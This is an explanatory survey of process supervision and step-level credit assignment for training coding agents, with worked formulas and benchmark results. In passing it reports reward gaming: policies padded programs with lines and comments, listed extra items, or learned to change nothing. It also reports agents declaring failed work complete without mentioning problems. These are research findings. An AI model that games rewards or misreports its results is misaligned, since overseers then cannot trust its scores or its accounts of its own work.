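# Process supervision and step-level feedback for training multi-step coding agents

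## Why one verdict at the end of a long coding run teaches little

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software repository with little or no human help. Given a bug report, it searches the code, opens and edits files, runs commands and submits the changed program. Developers train such agents partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts the same task several times, automated tests show which attempts worked, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the actions in the successful attempts more likely. An attempt may take a hundred actions, but the tests return a single pass or fail for all of them. Process supervision methods also judge the actions along the way and train the model on those judgements.

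A coding agent works in a loop. In the fairly typical set-up of Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the model takes one action and receives the output before choosing the next. One pass through the loop is a step, which consists of the model's reasoning, its action and the result. The whole sequence of steps on one task is a run (research papers also say "trajectory" or "rollout"). *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives its agent five tools, for searching, reading a file, editing a file, running a shell command and submitting. In the paper's notation, the model writes reasoning rᵢ and an action aᵢ when the environment is in state sᵢ, and the environment then moves to a new state sᵢ₊₁ that depends on sᵢ and aᵢ. In one of the paper's training experiments, the agent took 455,362 steps over 9,600 runs, or about 47 steps per run.

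### An eight-step run

Take a small invented case. A Python library misreads certain dates. The fault involves two files: A holds the date parser, and B holds code that uses the parser's output. Four tests fail because of the bug and must pass at the end; these are the target tests. Another 200 tests cover the rest of the library. They pass at the start and must keep passing, and programmers call them regression tests. An agent fixes the bug like this:

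| Step | Action | Target tests passing (of 4) | Regression tests passing (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search; the results list the paths of A and B | 0 | 200 |
| 2 | Read file A | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | Read an irrelevant file | 0 | 200 |
| 4 | Edit A | 2 | 199 |
| 5 | Run tests | 2 | 199 |
| 6 | Read file B | 2 | 199 |
| 7 | Edit B | 4 | 200 |
| 8 | Submit | 4 | 200 |

The edit in step 4 makes two of the four target tests pass. It also changes the form of the dates the parser returns, and one regression test now fails because B still expects the old form. In step 5 the agent runs the library's existing tests and sees that failure, but it does not see the target tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that on the standard benchmark the model gets only the text of the bug report and the repository as it stood before the fix.

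The outcome reward R is a single score for the finished run. It is 1 if all 204 tests pass and 0 otherwise. This run scores 1. An agent that submitted right after step 4 would score 0, the same as if it had submitted without opening a file.

### How the verdict changes the model

Researchers call the model being trained the policy because mathematically it is a rule that assigns a probability π(a | h) to each possible next action a, given the history h of the run so far. The model does this by assigning probabilities to tokens, the word fragments it writes, and an action's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Training changes the model's parameters θ to raise J(θ), the average reward over many runs.

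The probability of a whole run is a long product: the policy's probability for each action, times the environment's probability for each response. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's part then drops out of the derivative, since no change to the model's parameters alters how a given test suite responds to a given edit. What remains is the policy gradient, here for a run of eight steps:

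∇J(θ) = E[ Adv × ( ∇log π(a₁ | h₁) + ∇log π(a₂ | h₂) + … + ∇log π(a₈ | h₈) ) ]

Each term ∇log π(aₜ | hₜ) is the direction to move the parameters to make action aₜ more likely in situation hₜ. E is the average over runs. Adv is the advantage, which is the run's reward minus a baseline, roughly the reward expected on this task. The update makes every action in the run more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The basic method is called REINFORCE, and *Aligning to What?* (2025) traces it to a 1992 paper by Williams. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average gradient as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the run's own actions, and a good baseline makes the estimate less noisy.

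The advantage stands outside the bracket in this formula and carries no step number. Everything that goes wrong in the example follows from that.

To get a baseline, the common methods compare several runs on the same task. In REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Kool and colleagues proposed in 2019 and Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, applied to language models, the baseline for a run is the average reward of the other runs. Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at the date bug and two succeed, the run in the table being one of them. Of the other seven attempts one succeeded, so the baseline is 1/7 and

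Adv = 1 − 1/7 ≈ 0.86.

For each of the six failed runs, two of the other seven succeeded, which gives Adv = 0 − 2/7 ≈ −0.29.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, instead subtracts the mean of the whole group, here 0.25, and divides by the group's standard deviation, here 0.46. A successful run gets 1.62 and a failed one −0.54. Both figures are 1.89 times the RLOO values, so within this group the two methods push in the same directions and in the same proportions. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the main practical differences are in how each method penalises drift away from the original model and whether it clips the update to limit its size.

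With either method, all eight steps get the same number. The edit to B that completes the repair gets 0.86, and so does reading an irrelevant file in step 3. *ProCAP* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which studies general tool-using agents, calls credit within a run "completely flat" under GRPO. The update applies to every token the model wrote, but not to the prompt or the environment's replies.

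In one of the six failures, the agent makes the same search, reads A and then B, makes the same half-right edit to A, and submits without touching B. Every step gets −0.29, including the search that found both files, so the update makes the agent slightly less likely to look in the right place. Working out which steps caused a success or a failure is called the credit assignment problem. It is hard in long runs because, as *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) puts it, the outcome is "coarse and delayed" while the actions contribute very unequally.

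Training methods that give every action in a run the same credit do so partly to save resources. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, the critic, alongside the policy. The critic predicts from any point in a run how much reward is still to come, and an action that raises the prediction earns credit of its own. Shao and colleagues, who were training a model to answer mathematics questions, dropped the critic and took the baseline from the group instead, which cut the resources that training requires. *Aligning to What?* notes that REINFORCE and RLOO treat an entire completion as a single action. That simplification is tolerable for one written answer but harder to justify for a debugging session of 47 steps.

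The group comparison also fails when all eight runs receive the same reward, because every advantage is then zero and the tests contribute nothing to the update. If the agent solves a task 5% of the time, all eight attempts fail with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%. One of those failures may have repaired three of the four target tests, but that partial progress has no effect on the update. Tasks that are too easy also waste runs, since at a success rate of 97%, all eight attempts succeed 78% of the time. Cui and colleagues discard such groups and sample the task again, up to a limit, which keeps these groups out of the update but doesn't recover the compute used to run them.

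### What averaging can and cannot repair

Despite the complaint about step 3, flat credit does not systematically teach an agent to read useless files. The gradient averages over many runs, and a habit that makes no difference to success should turn up in failed runs too. If all eight attempts open the irrelevant file, the pushes on that habit from the two successes and six failures sum to 2 × 6/7 − 6 × 2/7 = 0. RLOO's gradient estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, however long the run is.

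Averaging out this noise takes many runs. Suppose the agent opens the irrelevant file in half of its runs, at random. The expected push on that habit is still zero, but in a single group of eight runs with two successes, the total push has a standard deviation of 0.70, nearly as large as the whole advantage of a successful run. The next group will push by a similar amount, again in a random direction. A run contains dozens of steps, each adding similar noise, and runs are slow. In the experiment with 9,600 runs, the model spent an average of 327 seconds per run just generating text. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, describes equal credit as diluting the signal "precisely where it is most informative".

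On this view, step feedback lets an agent learn the same thing from fewer runs. But it also adds a risk that giving every step the same credit does not, because step labels can be wrong in the same way every time. Noise shrinks as runs accumulate, while more training on consistently wrong labels reinforces the error.

### From mathematics to code

Outcome supervision trains a model on a judgement of the finished result alone. Process supervision trains it on judgements of steps or groups of steps, usually together with the final result. In the date example, a process label might give no credit to step 3, some to step 4 and a lot to step 7. A model that supplies such scores is a process reward model (PRM). GRPO had a version for step scores from early on. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), it normalises the reward for each step and then gives each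 token the sum of the normalised rewards from the steps that follow. An early action can therefore receive credit for progress it made possible, and two steps in the same run can have different advantages.

The distinction between outcome and process feedback comes from work on mathematics. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato and colleagues (2022) compared the two and distinguished wrong final answers from faults in the reasoning that leads to them, which they call trace error. Outcome feedback was enough to get final answers right and needed fewer labels, but feedback on the steps, or something that approximated it, helped to get the reasoning right. Their rule of thumb was to use outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists and process feedback elsewhere. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues introduced PRM800K, a dataset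 in which human labellers checked each step of a model's solutions. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents it as the representative example of human step labelling, which is accurate but costly and limited in scale. Early studies, including Lightman's, used models trained on step labels mostly to pick the best of several finished solutions.

There is a case for step feedback in programming, even though Uesato's rule seems to favor outcome feedback because tests are automatic and customers never receive the agent's reasoning. Tests are an incomplete measure, and some even reject correct patches. The rule also concerns which errors remain after training, whereas the main argument for step feedback in coding is about how many expensive runs training takes.

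The recipe from mathematics does not carry over unchanged, because a step in a written solution is a statement that a labeller can mark correct or incorrect, while a coding agent's step is an action that changes a state. Step 4 of the example makes two more target tests pass but breaks one regression test. It is neither correct nor incorrect, because whether the trade was worthwhile depends on what the agent does next. An action's value also depends on when the agent takes it. Reading A in step 2 supplies what the agent needs for the edit, but reading it again in step 6 would have added little.

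The changing state has a practical advantage, though, because a trainer can run the tests on the repository after any step. A half-finished argument in ordinary prose can't be checked so directly. Cui and colleagues observe that the final verdict is binary only because it compresses a much richer result, namely which target tests pass and which regression tests have broken. After step 4 of the example, 2 of 4 target tests and 199 of 200 regression tests pass.

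Exploration is also hard to score. A false line in a proof is a fault however the writer arrived at it, but a coding agent has to open a file to find out whether it matters. Step 3 was useless in hindsight, but whether it was a mistake depends on what the agent had reason to believe when it took the step. A trainer who punishes every such detour may end up with an agent that edits code before it has looked around. Step 5, by contrast, was useful because it revealed the test failure that sent the agent to file B. But a score that counts only newly passing tests would give it zero, since running the tests changes nothing in the repository.

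### The benchmark and the models

Studies of how to train coding agents usually report results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks that OpenAI published in August 2024. Each task comes from a resolved issue in one of 12 open-source Python repositories and includes the human-written fix (the reference patch) and two sets of tests. An agent solves a task only if all the tests pass after its change. To select the tasks, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems from the original 2023 SWE-bench and filtered out those with unclear descriptions or unsuitable tests. Most of the selected tasks are small. In the breakdown by Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), 455 of the 500 take up to an hour.

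The leading models now solve nearly every task in this benchmark. Vals AI tests every model with the same minimal command-line tool. On 1 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 led its ranking with 97.0%, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 with 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 96.2%. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark as saturated. OpenAI had already stopped reporting scores in February, partly because every frontier model it examined could reproduce the reference patch or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks, a sign that the models had seen those tasks in training. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) that about 30% of its tasks are broken.

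Most of the training experiments start with models far below this level. Cui and colleagues begin their bug-fixing experiments with Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model that solves 53.6% of SWE-bench Verified, averaged over four attempts per task. Vals AI lists the newer and larger Qwen 3.8 27B at 86.0%, but with different tools, so the figures are not strictly comparable. A method that helps a model that fails nearly half the tasks may do much less for one that fails 3% of them, and a benchmark near its ceiling cannot show whether it does.

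The same experiments show how much the model can learn from the final verdict alone. Cui and colleagues trained the nine-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 1,952 Python tasks, using 64 GPUs and 16 runs per task. The reward was the test outcome, with a small penalty for malformed commands. At the best checkpoint, the model's score rose from 53.6% to 58.2%, and its score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 30.8% to 33.9%. On SWE-bench Verified, it wrote less text per run but took more steps, averaging 113.5 compared with 79.6 before training. Some of the extra steps may be useful checks, but the outcome reward could not distinguish them from unnecessary ones because a direct repair and a roundabout one both score 1.

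## Dividing a programming task into steps and subtasks

Judging the middle of a run requires deciding where one judged piece ends and the next begins. A piece can be as small as a token or as large as the user's whole request. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, sorts training methods by this size, from tokens through segments of reasoning to complete turns, also called steps. Larger pieces are easier to check because they give the judge more information, but the result is less helpful in deciding what to change because it locates a mistake less precisely.

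### From tokens to whole requests

Training already adjusts the model token by token, so a trainer might want to judge each token too. *VETTA* (2026) does so in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. It first assigns a credit to each step, then raises or lowers the credit of individual tokens around that value. In one successful run, the agent had to look at a book under a desk lamp. The step that used the lamp received 1.875, and the words "desklamp" and "1" in that step received about 2.3 each. In the step that picked up the book, "take" gained 0.18 and "from" lost 0.70. Nobody can check these token-level numbers against the environment, because it responds only to complete commands.

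Predicting reward token by token is also awkward for a critic. Within a step, the text grows one token at a time, and then the environment's reply adds a whole block. *Turn-PPO* (2025) traces noisy advantage estimates to these jumps. A trainer who judges whole steps must still assign the credit to tokens. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) points out that when the training loss is an average over all tokens, a step's weight grows with its length. If the agent writes 400 tokens before opening the irrelevant file in step 3 of the date example and 100 tokens for the edit in step 7, equal credit gives step 3 about four times the weight of step 7.

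A line of code is the smallest unit that means much to a programmer, and a judge can check whether a failing test executes it. But lines in a patch depend on one another, and labels on lines cover only the edits, so the agent gets no credit for searching and reading. An action is the smallest piece that leaves the repository in a definite state. A judge can run the tests before and after it, or read the log and decide whether the action was sensible to try. Judging actions one at a time misses what they achieve together. For example, reading file A changes no test result, even though the edit in step 4 would have been impossible without it.

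Grouping neighbouring actions is a compromise between judging whole runs and judging single steps. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, favour groups because comparing whole runs makes it hard to tell which actions deserve credit, while estimates for single steps are noisy. A subtask is a group with a checkable goal, such as finding the faulty files. The judge can pass or fail it without knowing how the run ended, though wasted steps inside a successful subtask share its credit. Tests on the whole request come closest to what the user wants to know, but they give every step the same credit.

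Here is the eight-step run at three of these sizes:

| Unit | Pieces | What a judge with the tests and the reference patch finds |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Eight single steps | Step 4: two more target tests pass, one regression test breaks. Step 7: two more target tests pass, the regression test recovers. Other steps: no change |
| Subtask | Steps 1–3: find the fault. Steps 4–5: repair the parser. Steps 6–8: repair the code that uses it | One of the two faulty files read. Parser's target tests pass, one regression test broken. All tests pass |
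| Whole request | Steps 1–8 | All 204 tests pass |

When each action is scored separately, only the two edits receive credit from the tests. When the task is divided into three subtasks, the early steps receive some credit for finding half of the fault, including step 3, which was useless. The placement of the subtask boundaries also matters. Step 5 is grouped with the parser repair that it checked, but its benefit came in the next subtask.

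Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, compared several sizes while keeping the source of the signal the same. They trained Qwen3.5 models on 90 tasks in AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated apps and executable checks decide whether it has succeeded. After every step they reran the checks and measured the change in the fraction passed. They then credited this progress to different units. The table gives the percentage of 168 test tasks completed, averaged over three training runs:

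| Unit that receives the credit | 4B model | 9B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run, final outcome only | 66.3 | 72.8 | 75.0 |
| Whole run, outcome plus final progress | 65.4 | 74.8 | 76.4 |
| Milestone (steps grouped by the checks already passed) | 64.7 | 75.3 | 74.4 |
| Step | 71.5 | 78.2 | 78.7 |
| Token | 63.2 | 74.6 | 78.5 |

Crediting steps worked best for the two smaller models. At 35B the token version did as well, and the differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, which reached five points for some methods. The token version is also a weak test of token-level judgement, because it only reduces a step's reward evenly from its first token to its last, with no information about which tokens mattered. The comparison between steps and whole runs is more informative, at least for the smallest model, where adding progress to the run's total score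 had no effect but crediting the same progress to the step that made it added about five points.

### Subtasks fixed in advance

The simplest way to get checkable subtasks is to use the same ones for every bug. *SoRFT* (Ma, Peng and colleagues, 2025) splits bug-fixing into four subtasks: finding the files, finding the functions, finding the lines and writing the edit. It builds on Agentless, a framework that leads the model through set stages instead of letting it choose its own actions. In the first stage, the model receives the bug report and the repository's file structure and names the files to change. In later stages, it receives an outline of those files, then the text of the functions. The correct answers for each stage come from the pull request, the set of changes the project's developers used to fix the bug.

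An answer scores zero if it is empty or refers to code that isn't in the prompt. Otherwise the reward is an F-beta score, which combines precision (Prec, the share of the model's answers that appear in the pull request) with recall (Rec, the share of the pull request's items that the model named):

F_β = (1 + β²) × Prec × Rec / (β² × Prec + Rec)

The constant β sets how much recall counts relative to precision, and SoRFT uses β = 3. Suppose the pull request for the date bug changes files A and B. A model that names only A has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, so it scores 10 × 0.5 / 9.5 ≈ 0.53. A model that names A, B and two irrelevant files has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, so it scores 10 × 0.5 / 5.5 ≈ 0.91. With β = 1, both would score 0.67. Favoring recall makes sense in a pipeline, where a later stage can ignore an irrelevant file but cannot recover a missing one. The preference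 is strong enough that a list of 19 files that includes both A and B still scores higher than the answer that names only A.

Ma, Peng and colleagues also tried a cruder reward that gave full marks to any answer with at least one correct item. The model learned to reason less and list more items, since a longer list is more likely to contain a correct one. The F-beta score kept the length of the answers stable because every wrong item lowers precision.

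Training had two phases, both on 32 H20 GPUs. First the model imitated about 60,000 worked answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, after a filter had removed those that missed the pull request entirely. Then it practised on 30,000 more examples with PPO and the F-beta reward. These are the percentages of SWE-bench Verified solved:

| Model | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
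|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 7.6 | 18.0 | 21.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 25.6 | 28.8 | 30.8 |

Most of the gain came from imitation, partly because the models learned to format their edits correctly. The share of tasks on which the 7B model produced an edit that could be applied rose from 55.6% to 95.6%. Reinforcement learning added 3.4 and 2.0 points. More imitation does not seem to replace reinforcement learning, since a model that imitated 90,000 examples still fell short of the full method. But Ma, Peng and colleagues did not train a model on the final tests alone, so their results do not show how much the division into subtasks contributed. Both trained models also score far below the 53.6% at which the newer Qwen3.5-9B starts.

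Scores for each stage show where a model is weak. After training, the 7B model found a correct file in 77.8% of tasks, up from 59.8%, but a correct line in only 23.6%, up from 17.2%. However, dividing the task into fixed stages also imposes a rigid order of work. In the date example, the agent learns only after editing A that B needs changing, whereas a fixed pipeline requires the model to name B before editing anything. Scoring against the pull request can also give a low score to a valid repair that differs from it.

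Fixed stages seem to suit weak models better than strong ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 50.8% of the benchmark with Agentless and 53.0% with OpenHands, a framework in which the model chooses its own actions. Among small trained models, fixed stages did better. SoRFT solved 21.4%, while an earlier 7B model trained for OpenHands solved 10.6%. Ma, Peng and colleagues suggest that intermediate steps are easier to supervise in a pipeline, though the two models also differed in their training data.

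### Subtasks the agent sets itself

An agent can also divide a task into subtasks as it works. A long run fills up the model's context, the text it can take in at once, so *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent two extra commands. One opens a subtask with written instructions, and the other closes it with a summary. When the agent closes a subtask, the summary replaces its individual steps in the context. In the date example, steps 1 to 3 might shrink to a note that the parser is in A and that B uses its output.

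With ordinary GRPO, the agent used these commands poorly. It did bulky work in the main thread, or finished a subtask and carried on with the next job inside it. Sun and colleagues therefore added a penalty Q to individual tokens. Q is −1 for tokens in the main thread once that thread fills more than half of the context limit, except in steps that open a subtask. It is −0.2 for every token of a subtask if a small judging model, GPT-5-nano, finds that the agent strayed beyond its instructions. Tokens in a failed tool call also get −1. The advantage becomes

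Adv = (clip(R + Q, 0, 1) − mean) / std

where clip keeps the sum between 0 and 1, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's outcome rewards.

In the group of eight attempts with two successes, an unpenalised token in a successful run still gets 1.62. A token in a subtask that strayed gets (0.8 − 0.25) / 0.46 ≈ 1.19, and one with a penalty of −1 gets −0.54, the same as a token in a failed run. Penalties have no effect in failed runs, because R + Q is zero or less and the clip sets it to zero. This version of process supervision therefore differentiates credit between tokens in successful runs but gives every token in a failed run the same value. The penalties depend only on the agent's conduct, not on whether a subtask reached the right conclusion.

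The experiments used Seed-OSS-36B, a 36-billion-parameter model, with 740 training tasks and 50 training steps. The agent could hold 32,768 tokens at a time and open up to ten subtasks. On SWE-bench Verified it solved 49.2% of tasks before training, 56.4% after ordinary GRPO and 58.0% after GRPO with the penalties. The difference between the two trained versions is eight tasks out of 500. An ordinary agent with the same model and ten times the context reached 57.4% after GRPO, so the results support folding more as a way to use less context than as a way to solve more tasks.

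The penalties changed the agent's behaviour much more than its score. Compared with ordinary GRPO, they raised the share of runs that finished within the context limit from 61.2% to 96.2% and the share of subtasks that stayed within their instructions from 41.9% to 75.4%, and they shortened the main thread by about four fifths. Step feedback can evidently teach an agent to organise its work, but on this benchmark the better-organised agent fixed few additional bugs.

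Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HiPER*, give planning and execution separate credit. At every step, the model writes whether it is keeping its current subgoal or switching, then the subgoal itself, and then an action. A critic makes two kinds of prediction. V_high(s) is the expected reward from state s if the agent is about to choose a new subgoal, and V_low(s, o) is the expected reward if it continues with subgoal o. With discounting and smoothing switched off, the three advantages are

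- planning: G − V_high(s)
- execution: r + V_high(s′) − V_low(s, o)
- switching: (q − p) × (V_high(s) − V_low(s, o))

G is all the remaining reward in the run, r is the reward that arrives before the subgoal ends, and s′ is the state in which the agent chooses its next subgoal. In the switching formula, o is the old subgoal, q is 1 if the agent switches and 0 otherwise, and p is the probability of switching.

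Suppose the agent in the date example is working on the subgoal "repair the parser", and the critic's estimate of its chance of success is 0.3 just before the edit in step 4. When the agent chooses its next subgoal before step 6, the estimate is 0.6. The edit then gets an execution advantage of 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, whether or not the agent goes on to repair B. Under flat credit, the same edit got −0.29 in the run that stopped too early. The decision to switch subgoals gets a separate advantage. If continuing with the parser is worth 0.2 at that point and the agent had a 30% chance of switching, then switching gets 0.7 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.28, and continuing would have gotten −0.12.

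Peng and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. With Qwen2.5-7B, it succeeded in 97.4% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 85.4% for GRPO and 90.8% for the best earlier method in the comparison. On WebShop, it succeeded in 83.3%, compared with 75.2% for the best earlier method. They also tested the 1.5B model on ALFWorld to separate the effect of writing subgoals from the effect of separate credit. PPO alone succeeded in 68.2% of tasks, PPO with the same written subgoals but no separate credit in 81.3%, and the full method in 95.3%. So roughly half of the gain over PPO alone came from making the model state its subgoals.

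None of this involved programming. Household subgoals have clear end states, such as a clean cup, and the critic can learn the value of each from many similar runs. For a coding agent, the critic would have to estimate the value of a half-repaired repository that may not have appeared in its training.

### When one subtask depends on another

A subtask can pass a narrow check and still introduce a flaw. In the date example, if the check on "repair the parser" runs only the parser's two target tests, it passes after step 4 even though the edit broke a regression test. Often no test exposes the flaw, and it stays hidden until later work relies on the faulty code.

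*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) introduces a benchmark built around this kind of dependence. Its 69 tasks contain 574 "steps", each a complete request with two to four hours allotted. A task has 5 to 15 of these requests, and each starts from the code the agent left after the previous one. In one task, the agent builds a database engine, and the requests to add indexes rely on the storage code from the first request. In another, it writes an interpreter for Lua 5.1 and then upgrades it release by release to 5.5. Each request has its own hidden tests, most of which also recheck earlier behaviour, and an agent solves the task only if it passes the tests for every request.

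Nine models made four attempts at each task. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 56.8% of the requests but solving only 18.5% of the tasks. Of the 69 tasks, 38 went unsolved by every model. Across all models, agents passed 70.2% of the requests that followed a success and 14.1% of those that followed a failure. Lack of time explains little of this, since only 12% of failed requests ran close to the time limit. In 52% of the failures, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problem.

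The gap between 56.8% and 18.5% is not evidence on its own that errors spread. If every request had an independent 56.8% chance of success, an agent would pass eight in a row only about 1% of the time. Successes cluster, and the low pass rate after a failure is part of the same pattern. Inherited errors would produce this pattern, but so would some tasks being hard throughout. Starting each request from correct code would separate the two explanations, but Zeng and colleagues leave that comparison to future work.

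On one repository, *SWE-Milestone* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Flash, a cheap model, did better on independent tasks than GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did when they had to build on their own earlier code. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had ten agents extend software features in stages and compared agents at the same stage of the same task. Agents that had passed the previous stage passed the current stage's target tests 72.6% of the time, compared with 29.0% for agents that had failed the previous stage. Stronger agents are more likely to have passed the previous stage, so ability accounts for some of the difference. But three language models that examined the failed later stages attributed 72.9% of them at least partly to a defect from an earlier stage, and a human reviewer agreed with these labels in all 90 cases checked.

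When every stage of a run had passed its hidden target tests, the finished feature failed the corresponding tests for the whole only 7.3% of the time, so a good check on each subtask catches most problems. The agents' own tests were a poor substitute. When the agent's last test in a stage passed, the hidden target tests also passed in 52.7% of cases, barely more than the 50.4% for all stages. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error.

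These benchmarks evaluate agents that are already trained, but their results are also relevant to training with subtasks. SoRFT starts each stage from the correct answer to the previous one, so earlier errors don't affect later scores, but the model gets no practice in noticing them. HiPER's execution credit does account for how a subgoal affects later work, because it includes the value of the state in which the next subgoal begins. That helps only if the critic assigns a lower value to a parser that will break the code in B than to a sound one.

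## Labelling steps by running the code

A trainer can find out whether an edit helped by rerunning the tests, without relying on a critic's estimate. Researchers first tried this on single short programs, where a step was one line of code, and later on agents that work through a whole repository.

### Labels inside a single program

A partly written function usually won't run, so its lines can't be labelled by testing the code after each one. *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from a finished, correct program and alters it one line at a time. In its method, PRLCoder, a teacher model either mutates a line, which changes what it does, or refactors it, which keeps its behaviour the same. PRLCoder then runs the altered program against the tests and labels the new line positive if the program passes them all, and negative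 otherwise. The PRM trains on the problem, the lines up to and including the altered one, and the label. The programs came from MBPP, a collection of 974 short Python problems with three tests each. Ye and colleagues added tests because some faulty lines passed the original three.

These labels depend on the rest of the reference program. A line that stores results in a dictionary may be a good start to another solution, but it gets a negative label if the later lines only work with a list. After training on about 6,100 examples, the PRM correctly classified 84% of the good lines in a held-out set but only 65% of the bad ones.

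Ye and colleagues then used the PRM's scores as rewards to train CodeT5+, a small model with 770 million parameters. On 100 test problems, its success rate with a single attempt rose only slightly, from 18.0% to 18.7%. Training with a reward model that had learned from the same data but scored only finished programs raised it to 20.1%. When the model had 80 attempts at each problem and needed only one success, PRLCoder, the version trained on line-level rewards, solved 63.8%, compared with 57.9% for the version trained on finished-program scores and 60.3% for the model before either kind of training. Line-level rewards seem to have kept the model's attempts more varied.

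In *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2024) have the policy write a program, then search for the line where it went wrong. They cut the program after a given line and have the policy write up to 20 new endings. If any ending passes all the tests, the lines before the cut count as correct. Binary search finds the first line after which none of the endings passes. In a five-line program, the first cut comes after line 3. If an ending passes, the next cut comes after line 4, and if none passes there, line 4 is labelled as the error. A program of 100 lines needs about seven cuts and at most 140 endings, whereas checking every line could take 2,000.

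The search is logically sound because if the first four lines can lead to a correct program, so can the first three. But the "first wrong line" it finds is only the first line after which the policy failed to complete a correct program in 20 tries. If the policy can finish a valid but difficult opening 5% of the time, all 20 tries fail with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%, and the opening is wrongly labelled incorrect.

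The resulting PRM had two uses in PPO. As a dense reward, it scored the program at the end of every line, and Dai and colleagues added these scores to the test result, with a weight of 0.25 for programs that failed and 0.025 for those that passed. It also supplied the critic's initial parameters. That suits it well, because whether the policy can still finish from here is a crude version of what a critic predicts. The table gives the percentage of 612 LiveCodeBench problems solved on the first attempt, after training on a dataset with about 30,000 coding problems:

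| Use of the PRM | Qwen2.5-7B | Doubao-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| None (PPO with test results) | 27.5 | 28.2 |
| Dense reward | 28.5 | 28.9 |
| Critic's starting point | 29.6 | 28.2 |
| Both | 30.1 | 29.8 |

The gains depended on which labels the PRM was trained on. With all the labels, Doubao-Lite scored 26.9%, which is worse than with no PRM. It scored 29.8% when the PRM was trained only on programs that failed at first but began with code the policy could complete correctly. The policy also collected reward without writing better code, first by adding lines and then by adding comments. Dai and colleagues responded by dividing the reward by the number of lines and giving comments a neutral label.

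### Why counting tests misleads

A complete program can run as it is, and a test suite returns a result for every test. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, use those results directly. Their model has up to four tries at a competitive programming problem and submits a whole program each time. Each try earns

r = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₘpₘ

where pⱼ is 1 if the program passes test j and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is the weight of that test. With equal weights, r is simply the share of tests passed. This pass rate gives many more groups of attempts a usable signal, but on its own it trained Qwen3-8B worse than the all-or-nothing reward on three of five benchmarks. On problems from the programming site Codeforces, the model solved 29.4% with the pass rate and 31.6% with the all-or-nothing reward.

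Pass rates can mislead because most tests are easy. For 53% of the training problems, the untrained model already passed more than 90% of the tests over 80% of the time. Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with a suite of 100 easy tests and 10 hard ones. Program A passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones, while program B passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones. A has the higher pass rate, 82% to 50%, although only B has made progress on what the model cannot yet do. Giving hard tests more weight is not enough, because there are so many easy tests. If an easy test counts 0.15 and a hard one 0.67, A still scores higher, 13.5 to 10.85.

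Their method, VeRPO, therefore also divides each weight by the number of similar tests:

w = exp(−2ρ) / (N(ρ) + δ)

Here ρ is the share of the group's programs that pass the test, N(ρ) is a smoothed count of tests with a similar pass rate, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. An easy test now has a weight of about 0.0015 and a hard one 0.067, so B scores higher, 0.41 to 0.135. VeRPO adds the resulting advantage to the ordinary advantage for the final outcome. With four tries per problem, it solved 40.4% of the Codeforces problems, and it averaged 3.1 points higher than GRPO across six benchmarks.

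Counting tests is even more misleading in a repository, where regression tests usually far outnumber target tests. In the date example, fixing the whole bug raises the pass rate by 4/204, or about two percentage points, which is less than the drop from breaking five regression tests. In *CodeLift*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent on the raw pass rate, and its performance soon collapsed. Doing nothing was the safest option for the agent, because the average penalty for regressions was 3.7 times the average reward for progress, and 58.3% of the positive advantages went to patches that left the pass rate unchanged.

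Overlapping tests are another problem, since ten tests of the same function may all pass or fail together. CodeLift merges tests that have the same results on every patch in the group, and merges patches that have the same results on every test. It then weights each set of merged tests in proportion to the share of distinct patches that fail it. Suppose that of eight attempts at the date bug, two succeed, one stops after the edit to A, and five change nothing. Merging leaves three distinct patches. The two target tests that the edit to A repairs get a combined weight of 1/4, the other two target tests get 1/2, and the regression test that the edit breaks gets 1/4. The 199 tests that every patch passes get zero weight. A full repair scores 1. The half repair scores 0.25, the same as no repair, because it gains 1/4 from the tests it repairs and loses 1/4 on the test it breaks.

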